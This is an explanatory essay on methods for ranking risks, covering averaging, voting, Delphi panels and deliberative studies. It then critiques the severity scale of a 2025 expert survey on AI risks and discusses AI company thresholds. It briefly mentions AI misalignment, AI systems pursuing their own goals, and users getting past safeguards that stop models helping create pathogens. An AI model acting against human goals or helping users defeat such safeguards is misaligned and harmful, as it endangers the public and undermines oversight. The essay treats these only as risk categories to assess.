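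People often can't tell whether they disagree about facts or values. One test is to ask each of them how they would rank the risks if the other's facts were right. If each person's answer matches the other's original ranking, they disagree only about facts. The test can also show that an apparent value judgement depends partly on facts. An official who wants a = 1.5 because disasters wreck local economies may accept a = 1 once analysts add that damage to the consequence score.

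### Experts, the public and the people at risk

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews research on how experts and the public differ in judging risk. In one study, several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. The other groups could estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, but their rankings also depended on other things.

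Slovic and his colleagues found that two clusters of features explained much of the pattern. One is dread, which people feel most about hazards that they cannot control, that could kill many people at once, or that fall unfairly on some people or on future generations. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

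Ignorance of the death rates therefore explains only part of the gap. Concern about unfamiliar hazards may be a sensible factual judgement, because estimates for a new technology are less reliable than those for an old one. Concern about many deaths at once may reflect a consequence weight above 1. Concern about unfair exposure is a value judgement that estimates of annual deaths leave out. But dread can lead people to overestimate how likely a harm is, and better information should correct that.

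Surveys of risk rankings rarely show whether people disagree because they weigh harms differently or because they estimate likelihoods differently. Project Learning Tree's teaching sheet *Perceived Risk for 24 Activities* reproduces a survey in which a random sample of American adults and professionals at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked the same 24 risks. The public worried more than the professionals about unlikely events with severe consequences. They may have wanted to give disasters extra weight, or they may have thought those disasters more likely than the professionals did.

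Who bears the harm also matters. Suppose a region replaces ten small waste dumps with one incinerator, which cuts expected pollution deaths from three a decade to two but concentrates them in one neighbourhood. Experts who count deaths across the region will call this an improvement. Residents near the incinerator may accept these figures and still rate its risk as high. Some may be rating their own risk instead of the region's, and a clearer question would remove that disagreement. Others may believe it is wrong to protect a region by concentrating danger on a few people, and they would still disagree however the question was worded.

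### Averaging ratings

Averaging is the easiest way to combine views, but it often goes wrong on ordinal scales. If two people rate the consequences of risks C and D from 1 to 5, relabelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 keeps their order but can change which risk has the higher average.

| Risk | Ratings | Mean | Relabelled ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 5 | 3 | 1 and 625 | 313 |
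| D | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 25 and 125 | 75 |

Risk D ranks first with the original labels and risk C with the new ones, although both sets of labels put the levels in the same order.

The raters can settle the ranking if they know how much harm each level stands for. If each level is five times as bad as the one below, and each rater is equally likely to be right about the size of the harm, then C has an expected harm of 313 units and should rank first. The same applies to likelihood. Suppose each likelihood level is ten times the one below, and two raters put a risk at level 5 (1 in 10) and level 1 (1 in 100,000). Their mean rating is level 3, or 1 in 1,000. But if the two raters are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 1 in 20, which is 50 times what the mean rating implies.

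With an odd number of raters, the median, or middle rating, falls in the same category whatever numbers label the categories, as long as their order is kept. But ratings of 2, 2 and 5 have the same median as 2, 2 and 2, so the median doesn't reflect the view of the rater who expects a catastrophe.

Averages are harder to justify when people disagree about values. Suppose one official thinks a death is as bad as a loss of £2 million and another thinks it is as bad as £8 million. The mean is £5 million per death. If they state the same views as deaths per million pounds, the figures are 0.5 and 0.125, and the mean is 0.3125, or £3.2 million per death. An accident that kills 100 people is worse than a loss of £400 million at £5 million per death but not at £3.2 million, although the officials' opinions have not changed. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) is £4 million either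 way, but neither official believes in that rate.

Averaging scores from people with different consequence weights can let one person decide the ranking. The earlier risks A (a 1 in 10 chance of one death) and B (a 1 in 10,000 chance of 500 deaths) score 0.1 and 0.05 at a = 1, and 0.1 and 25 at a = 2. If 399 people use a = 1 and one person uses a = 2, B's mean score is 0.11, so B ranks first even though 399 people rank A first. If they count deaths in hundreds instead, A ranks first. Changing the unit doesn't change anyone's own ranking, but it changes how much each person's scores influence the mean.

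Some researchers still use averages. In *Tool for identifying occupational exposures and risks in agriculture (TIERRA)*, researchers asked people to rate hazards in Ugandan coffee farming, showed them the mean likelihood and severity ratings, and then had six small groups discuss and rank the hazards. Using a mean to start a discussion does less harm than using it as the result, but a chart of every rating would also let the groups see where they disagreed.

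### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting on pairs of risks needs no numbers, but the results can contradict one another. Suppose a safety board consists of a doctor, an ecologist and an accountant. They agree that three accidents are equally likely and agree on the consequences of each.

| Accident | Deaths | Wetland destroyed | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory explosion | 40 | None | £50 million |
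| River spill | 5 | 300 hectares | £10 million |
| Power failure | 1 | 20 hectares | £400 million |

The doctor ranks the accidents by deaths, the ecologist by damage to the wetland and the accountant by cost.

| Member | Ranked first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Explosion | Spill | Power failure |
| Ecologist | Spill | Power failure | Explosion |
| Accountant | Power failure | Explosion | Spill |

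The doctor and the accountant rank the explosion above the spill. The doctor and the ecologist rank the spill above the power failure. The ecologist and the accountant rank the power failure above the explosion. Each accident therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority votes form a cycle instead of a ranking. If the chair puts two accidents to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

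If three people ranked three risks at random, majority voting would produce a cycle about 6 per cent of the time. With ten risks and many voters, the chance that no risk beats all the others is nearly half. Real opinions are less random, because most people agree that certain risks are worse than others.

Cycles also cannot happen if an odd number of people agree on the facts, rank risks by p × c^a and disagree only about a. If two risks tie at some value of a, people with a higher a rank the more severe risk first, and people with a lower a rank the more likely one first. The person with the middle value is always in the majority, so the majority's ranking is that person's ranking. The same reasoning applies when people disagree only about one exchange rate. A cycle requires disagreement about at least two values, which the safety board has because comparing three harms takes two exchange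 rates.

Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule escapes problems of this kind entirely. If there are at least two people and three risks, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one risk above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two risks depends only on how each person orders those two.
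- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Rules that award points by rank break the condition about pairs of risks. Suppose five officials give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three of them rank a flood first, a cyber-attack second and a drought third. The other two rank the cyber-attack first, the drought second and the flood third. The cyber-attack gets 7 points, the flood 6 and the drought 2. If the government then drops the drought from its register and repeats the exercise with 1 point for first place, the flood beats the cyber-attack by 3 points to 2, although no official has changed how they rank the two.

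Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that every group ranking is arbitrary or unfair, because it covers only rules that use nothing except rankings and must work for every possible set of them. Some disagreements are more orderly than that, as the case of a single disputed weight shows. If people state how much worse they consider one harm than another, a rule can also use those amounts. Someone then has to decide how to compare one person's numbers with another's, and the group of 400 shows how easily that can go wrong.

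A finished matrix meets the condition about pairs because each risk's cell depends only on that risk's own ratings. This is possible because the matrix's designers have already chosen the exchange rates between harms and the weight of consequence against likelihood. A group that adopts a matrix therefore moves its disagreement about values to the stage when someone draws up the scales.

Voting can also improve accuracy on questions of fact. If three people each have an independent 70 per cent chance of correctly judging which of two accidents is more likely, a majority of them will be right 78 per cent of the time. A vote about how many deaths equal a lost wetland does not become more accurate in this way. The reason to hold such a vote is that it gives each person an equal say.

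### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers circulate the answers without names, and the experts may revise their own in one or more further rounds. This lets the experts learn from each other while reducing the influence of the most senior or talkative member.

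Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the method to AI companies, mainly for collecting forecasts, and they class it as a technique for analysing risks, not for deciding which risks are acceptable. That classification seems right, because experts who revise a forecast after reading a colleague's reasons may be correcting a mistake.

Some organisers also use the method for judgements of importance. In *Assessment of Critical Health and Safety Risks in Homes*, researchers asked service providers from several professions to rate what an assessor should check in the homes of people who hoard. They wanted a list that every profession could share, so agreement was useful in itself. But if a panel were choosing an exchange rate between deaths and money, the answers might converge only because the minority had got tired of explaining their answers, and organisers who stopped at that point would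 mistake fatigue for agreement. Surveys of experts on the risks of AI, covered in the next section, have a similar problem.

Goossens and Cooke also object to giving all experts equal weight. They say that this may achieve a political consensus, but they want a rational one. They ask the experts questions whose answers the analysts know or will learn, and give more weight to experts whose estimates prove accurate and informative. For example, an engineer whose past estimates of pipe failures were usually close would count for more than one whose estimates were not. This method can improve a likelihood scale, but it can't set an exchange rate between harms, because nobody can check an estimate of how bad it is to lose a wetland against a known answer.

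### Groups that ranked risks together

In deliberation, people discuss the evidence and their reasons before they decide. In *Understanding Risk*, a committee of the US National Research Council argued that describing a risk involves value judgements and so requires a dialogue between technical experts and affected citizens. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and tested a way to organise such a dialogue.

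*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes the method and the imaginary middle school created to test it, whose pupils faced 22 health and safety risks. The researchers defined the risks, chose attributes to describe them, such as expected deaths and the quality of scientific understanding, and wrote a summary sheet on each risk in a standard format. Participants then ranked the risks in two ways. They ordered the risks directly (the holistic procedure), and they weighted the attributes so that the researchers could calculate a ranking (the multi-attribute procedure). Comparing the two rankings shows people where their overall impression differs from their stated priorities.

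Morgan, DeKay and colleagues also ran the method with lay groups, but in the main published test, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), 218 risk managers ranked the school's risks alone and in groups. The holistic and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent, and participants were satisfied with the results. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings despite some disagreement about which attributes mattered most, though agreement was lower for a set of risks that the researchers classed as high-variance. The rankings in the Dutch national assessment also changed little when the weights did.

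The school's risks were also imaginary, so nobody's job or child was at stake. People defending a real budget might have been harder to bring to agreement.

The RAND study applied the method to real hazards. In autumn 2012, researchers held three workshops in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica, California, with 26 members of the public, who were each paid $100 for five or six hours. The participants ranked ten threats to the United States, including hurricanes, pandemic influenza, oil spills and a terrorist nuclear explosion. A four-page sheet described each threat using 17 attributes. Participants first ranked the threats alone and compared their ranking with one calculated from the attributes they cared about. They then agreed on a group ranking, and afterwards each made a private ranking that could differ from the group's.

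One measure of agreement is the average correlation between rankings across all pairs of participants, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Risks ranked | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| School health and safety | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Environmental risks, in China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
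| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

*Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that the Chinese trial found no substantial effect of cultural differences, such as more deference to technical experts, on how well the method worked.

The homeland security groups put influenza, hurricanes and earthquakes near the top, and anthrax and cyber-attacks at the bottom. They disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first, another third and another sixth. They argued mostly about a fact, the likelihood of such an attack. Some participants thought it very unlikely because no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others thought it almost inevitable in the long run. The summary sheets couldn't settle the question, because the estimates for this threat had the widest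 range of the ten threats.

Participants also rated the greatest number of deaths in a single event as one of the three attributes that concerned them most, along with average deaths per year and average serious injuries. This value judgement about large disasters did not change the order of the ten threats much, since the average of the participants' final rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with a ranking by expected deaths.

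Agreement may have risen because people began with different beliefs about the facts and then read the same sheets. Participants did report that they knew little at first and learned something at every stage. But group pressure could also have raised agreement. In a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a result, participants' final private rankings were more strongly associated with their group's ranking (a coefficient of 0.66) than with their own first ranking (0.36). Participants said their groups had encouraged different opinions, which makes pressure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

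*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* later compared the workshop rankings with those from a nationally representative survey, and found the workshop rankings better informed, with fewer signs of bias. But the survey represented the country much better than the 26 workshop volunteers did. A government that wants informed public values would need to choose participants as carefully as in the survey and give them as much time as in the workshops.

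Groups may make better judgements if each member makes their own first. In *Identifying factors contributing to social vulnerability through a deliberative Q-Sort process*, experts in Taiwan ranked the factors that make people vulnerable to heat, first individually and then in groups. The groups' final rankings were broadly consistent with the averages of the individual rankings, which suggests that no one person dominated.

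Members of the Carnegie Mellon team thought a ranking alone gave decision makers too little information. In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) called for a "thick description" that also records where participants agreed and disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. From such a description of the homeland security groups' results, an official would learn that participants disagreed about how likely the nuclear threat was, despite its middling average, and that more intelligence might reduce the disagreement.

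### Experts' rankings at the Environmental Protection Agency

The Carnegie Mellon work responded to an earlier attempt by EPA to rank risks, *Unfinished Business* (1987). About 75 of the agency's managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained after existing controls, using data where they had it and their own judgement where they did not. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, damage to ecosystems, and welfare effects such as harm to property and crops.

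The participants managed to agree on these rankings but did not merge them into one, so they did not have to decide how many cancers are as bad as a damaged estuary. Anyone who wanted a single list of priorities had to make that judgement themselves.

The experts' rankings did not match the agency's spending. Indoor air pollution and global warming ranked fairly high but received little effort, while hazardous waste sites ranked lower but received a lot. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates. Polls at the time showed high concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming.

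The staff who wrote the study noted that some problems might rank low because the agency was controlling them, so they did not conclude that the agency was simply wrong. A ranking of remaining risk can't show what would happen if the money moved elsewhere, and an agency that followed it blindly might cut a programme whose success had lowered the risk. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also pointed to obstacles outside the agency's control, including detailed legal requirements and pressure from politicians and the public.

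William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the study. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts. Its report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), urged the agency to direct its efforts to where they could reduce risk most, and to take damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to health. The second recommendation is a value judgement, which scientists have no special authority to make.

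According to the editor of EPA Journal (1991), Reilly used the report to open a national debate about whether Congress and the agency should rely more on science in setting priorities. GAO, Congress's auditor, repeated the finding that the agency's funding followed public opinion more closely than scientific assessments. Supporters of ranking thought this showed waste, at a time when the country was spending about $100 billion a year on environmental protection. People who wanted cost-benefit tests for all environmental rules also used *Unfinished Business* to support their case.

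Critics replied that the public's priorities were not just mistakes. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein argued in *Reclaiming Environmental Law* (1992) that comparing total risks neglects how fairly they are distributed. A family living beside a leaking waste site did not choose it and may gain nothing from it. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, may kill far more people, but no company put it there. Someone who thinks the government's first priority should be to stop people from harming others can accept the experts' estimates of both risks and still rank the waste site higher.

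This dispute went on partly because both sides were partly right. The experts were better qualified to say that the public underestimated indoor air pollution, but not to say how much fairness or ecosystems should count. A single ranking combined both kinds of claim, so readers could not tell them apart.

### Who sets the scales

A single accountable official can avoid many of these problems. One consistent person's ranking cannot form a majority cycle, and everyone knows whom to blame for it. In Arrow's terms, such an official is a dictator, because their ranking always prevails. This may be acceptable in a democracy if voters or legislators can remove the official. But officials have their own interests, which a matrix may reflect.

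For example, according to the UK government's fact sheet *National Security Risk Assessment*, officials analysed the likelihood and impact of risks for the 2010 assessment, and the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, judged which were the most important. The council put terrorism, cyber-attacks, major accidents or natural hazards, and international military crises in the highest of three tiers. A large conventional attack on the UK was in the lowest.

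Blagden (2018), in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, accepts that weighing severity against likelihood is useful for strategy but finds nine limitations in the British approach. Several concern who makes the assessment. Blagden points out that a fairly small group of officials does the work and answers to a few senior ministers, and that even government departments have different ideas of the national interest. Blagden sees how much danger to accept as a political and moral choice for a society, one that experts cannot settle objectively.

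Blagden told the House of Lords' Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) that ministers add risks or widen the categories because they do not want a crisis to prove their public list wrong. The 2015 assessment, for example, included "instability overseas", which is certain to happen somewhere. Blagden had told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence and Security Review* (2015) inquiry that it was hard to think of anything that such categories would leave out. A register that covers everything may protect its owners from criticism, but it does not set priorities.

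Broad categories also hide value judgements about severity. Blagden's example is terrorism, which could mean the murder of one soldier or a nuclear attack many times worse than the attacks of 11 September 2001. Choosing which scenario represents "terrorism" largely decides where it ranks. Categories can also overlap. The 2010 assessment put an international military crisis in the top tier and a chemical, biological or nuclear attack in the second, although such an attack is the worst thing the crisis could lead to.

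The department in charge also affects which risks get attention. In 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which plans for domestic emergencies, ran the process. Blagden suggested that this might explain why floods received so much attention and conflict between states so little. Diplomacy could also reduce the attention given to conflict between states, since a government may not want to name a powerful trading partner as a threat in a public document.

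The Royal Geographical Society reported in 2021 that over 100 risk owners, mostly in government, wrote scenarios, which the secretariat assessed and outside experts and scientific advisers then examined. In 2016, a UK parliamentary committee had asked for outside engagement to be more than a "tick-box exercise", and for "red teams", groups that attack the assumptions behind a plan. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* later recommended that diverse stakeholders challenge risk assessments.

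These reforms mostly bring in more expertise, which helps to estimate likelihoods and find scenarios that officials have missed. They do less to settle whether 40 deaths should share a boundary with £100 million, because an engineer or an insurer has no more authority on that than a nurse or a farmer. It would be better for specialists to estimate what might happen and for ministers to choose the exchange rates and the consequence weight, after hearing from groups like those in the ranking studies. Ministers could first use sensitivity analysis to check which disagreements change the ranking.

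Ministers may not want to put their names to a price for a death, although the Treasury already publishes one for spending decisions. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding such judgements. A government has good reason to hide how an enemy could disable a power station, but an enemy learns nothing useful from knowing how many deaths officials treat as equal to a loss of £1 billion.

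## Ranking the risks of AI on one scale

A company that develops advanced AI may have to compare dangers as different as an engineered pandemic, widespread fraud and a public that no longer agrees on basic facts. Koessler and Schuett reviewed methods from other industries that such companies could use, and they strongly recommend risk matrices for this.

### Advice to AI companies

Koessler and Schuett suggest building on Khlaaf's (2023) matrix for the harms AI does to society. That matrix already counts a death as catastrophic, so they would add a higher level called "global". A company could also put its financial and reputational risks on the same grid, which would add more exchange rates between kinds of harm. They would consider giving consequence more weight than likelihood, because the likelihoods of AI catastrophes are very uncertain.

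They expect consequence ratings to depend on basic ethical questions, such as the value of happiness, suffering and equality. They write that a trillion deaths are clearly worse than 100 million, but that it is very hard to compare such outcomes with lasting damage to the environment or with "epistemic degradation", a decline in people's ability to know what is true. A trillion is more than a hundred times the number of people alive, so even the easy comparison involves a judgement to count people who have not been born.

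One way Koessler and Schuett suggest to make the task easier is to rate the sources of a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. For example, a company could rate the chance that users get past each safeguard that stops a model from helping terrorists create a pathogen. The company then doesn't need to compare harms, as long as every source leads to the same catastrophe. But a company choosing between safeguards against pathogens and safeguards against disinformation must still decide how bad each outcome would be.

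The other option replaces likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how poorly existing controls would prevent or limit the harm. This helps when nobody can estimate a likelihood. But a threat that arises every week and one that arises once a century would get the same priority if the defences against them were equally weak. The consequence scale would also still be just as hard to write.

### The 2026 Delphi study

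Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks on one scale. They ran three anonymous Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts finished all three.

The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. It runs from unfair discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 34 people had the expertise to rate environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency.

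For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. An expert could give 50 points to "substantial", 40 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". This avoids having to pick a single outcome to stand for the whole risk, as raters do in an ordinary matrix.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while under "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts against them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

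Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
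| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe also stayed above 10 per cent for environmental harm (12 per cent) and for inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and it was at least 5 per cent for every risk.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out a model that helped somebody build a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

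The probabilities may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. But one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, which explains part of the gap.

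After repeated rounds, experts still differed sharply over how many points to give to catastrophe, and the researchers did not claim that the rounds had produced agreement about severity. To save time, later rounds came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, so an expert may have left an answer unchanged out of either conviction or fatigue.

### Exchange rates in the severity scale

The scale covers ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, and harm to human rights, democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues adapted it from work by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by the researcher Simon Mylius. These are four of its ten columns:

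| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
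| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state |

Treating the casualties at level 3 as deaths, which seems right because level 2 excludes deaths, gives these exchange rates between deaths and money:

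| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 3 | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Start of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The cost per death falls a hundredfold within level 4, because that level covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of financial losses. By the start of level 5, it is about a thirtieth of the British value of a statistical life and less than a hundredth of the American one. In the UK's National Risk Register, by contrast, the cost per death rises with the size of the disaster.

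One expert wrote that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where AI was doing a great deal of good. The scale equates a death with $100,000 in losses, so it rates a million people losing that year's pay as severe as a million deaths.

The designers could make the scale consistent by changing either the death threshold or the dollar threshold for level 5. At the American value of $14.2 million per death, a loss of $100 billion matches about 7,000 deaths, so level 5 could start at 7,000 deaths. More outcomes would then count as catastrophic, and the chances of catastrophe would rise. Or level 5 could start at a loss of $14 trillion, to match a million deaths, and the chances would fall. The finding about 18 risks therefore depends partly on which column the designers take as correct.

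Saeri and colleagues raised one of these boundaries, the start of Level 5, from a loss of $10 billion to $100 billion. They did so after learning in a pilot with six experts that some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion each year. The change made the exchange rate at that boundary ten times higher and left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. One expert asked where to put these losses, but the researchers chose not to add a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer.

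The columns without numbers also imply exchange rates between harms. Level 4 includes an authoritarian takeover, a loss of $100 million, and a breach of the personal data of slightly more than a million people. Level 5 requires a global collapse of democracy or an authoritarian "lock-in", which would be hard or impossible to reverse. Many people would think the takeover of a single large country was far worse than such a data breach, and would want it at level 5.

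Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They ask how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and say the examples at each level may not be equivalent, since authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also say that small changes to the examples could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line, which they chose as a reference point for comparison, not an objective limit. They think a better scale would need its own Delphi study. Such a study could make the levels clearer, but agreement among AI experts would not show that the exchange rates between harms were right.

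### The highest harm sets the rating

According to MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group that led the study, experts had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. Under this worst-harm rule, the column where level 5 is easiest to reach has the most influence on the results.

For many risks, that column is probably financial loss. Suppose that AI scams cost $100 billion over five years and kill nobody, while bad medical advice from AI systems contributes to 900,000 early deaths and costs $5 billion. The scams would be rated catastrophic and the medical advice only severe. At the American value of a statistical life, the deaths are equivalent to a loss of $12.8 trillion, or 128 times the loss from the scams.

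Some experts added up many small frauds when they judged the harm from scams. One wrote that AI scams already exceeded the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", which is $100 billion spread over five years. Another expert might have counted only single disasters. The survey question, how likely each level of harm was over five years, allows either reading. The difference matters to anyone who thinks a large disaster is worse than many small harms with the same total.

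Adding up harm across the world also makes the bottom of the scale almost useless, because a single death rules out levels 1 and 2. One expert gave those levels almost no points for disinformation because propaganda in the war in Ukraine had already led to deaths, and another thought that one court case with invented citations could cost $10,000. This left experts with roughly three levels for most risks, which helps explain why the highest mean scores are so close together.

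Experts also had to decide what to compare the harm with. One described a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who may then miss a transplant and die. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or compare them with what would happen if the patients had to rely on a costly test that their insurance might not cover. After Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar point. He wrote that if the probabilities would be much the same for harm from all sources, AI might not have increased the risks at all.

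These ambiguities weaken one of the study's main conclusions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is clearly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths. A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, a hundred times the British limit of 0.02 per cent a year for an accident that kills 50 people at one industrial site. But that limit concerns deaths, and a risk can reach level 5 in this study without killing anyone. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to know which kind of harm each expert had in mind.

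### Averaging the levels

The study ranks risks by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each severity level's number by its probability and adds the results. An expert who gives 50 points to substantial harm, 40 to severe and 10 to catastrophic scores the risk at 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6.

Weighting severity scores by probability and adding them treats an ordinal scale as if its steps were equal. A risk that is certain to kill 100 people scores 4. A risk with a 70 per cent chance of killing two million people, and otherwise negligible harm, scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. The second risk ranks lower, although its expected deaths are 14,000 times as high.

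The implied consequence weight is close to zero. Subtracting 1 from every level number makes negligible harm count as 0, severe harm as 3 and catastrophic harm as 4, and it does not change the ranking because each risk's probabilities add up to 1. Level 5 (catastrophic) starts at 10,000 times as many deaths as level 4 (severe), so the weight between them is ln(4/3) / ln 10,000, or about 0.03. Few people who worry about AI catastrophes would choose a weight that low, and Koessler and Schuett suggest giving consequence more weight instead.

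The published order changes if the risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe instead of their mean severity. Mitigations lowered the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, by 8 percentage points to 9 per cent, so the chance under business as usual was about 17 per cent. That is higher than the 12.8 per cent for false information, but of the two, only false information is in the top five by mean severity. For a reader who cares most about catastrophes, the chance of catastrophe (level 5), which the study also reports, is the better measure.

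Even that measure doesn't distinguish between harms within level 5, so a million deaths and human extinction get the same rating, although extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. This is a large omission for a technology whose critics worry about extinction. A sixth level, like the "global" level that Koessler and Schuett propose, would partly fix this.

### Concerns that the scale misses

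Saeri and colleagues also let each of the 272 experts choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber-attacks came first (26.8 per cent of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6 per cent each).

The two lists share some top entries, but overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity and 8th by concern. The study defines overreliance as trusting or depending on AI systems too much, which can lead to emotional dependence, poor decisions, and a loss of autonomy and social ties. None of the ten columns measures the loss of autonomy or social ties, so these harms affect the severity rating only if they lead to deaths, financial losses or another listed harm. One expert worried that overreliance would slowly erode people's judgement and be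 very hard to reverse.

The gap does not prove that the scale is flawed. Only experts in a risk rated its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people outside a field may find some of its dangers more vivid, or that experts care about things the scale does not fully capture. Asking the same people both questions, and then why their answers differed, would help separate these explanations.

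Harm to AI systems has no column either. The researchers told experts to rate AI welfare by adapting the human rights column, which many found difficult. The study's charts leave this risk out, and Saeri and colleagues warn that its low ratings are not evidence that it is unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

One expert put the chance that AI systems can suffer at 0.0001 per cent, but thought that if they could, the suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. The survey had no way to record that severity, so on its scale this opinion would look the same as a 0.0001 per cent chance of losing $100 billion.

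### Thresholds for AI companies

AI companies mostly avoid ranking different harms by setting a separate limit for each danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.
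- A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safety measures.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage.

Thresholds for AI can be based on computing power, capabilities or risk, but only a risk threshold has to state how much harm is acceptable at what likelihood. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide, and by mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that relied on them. Koessler and colleagues found that these companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. The same capability may be much less dangerous if few malicious people have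 access to the model, or if society has good defences.

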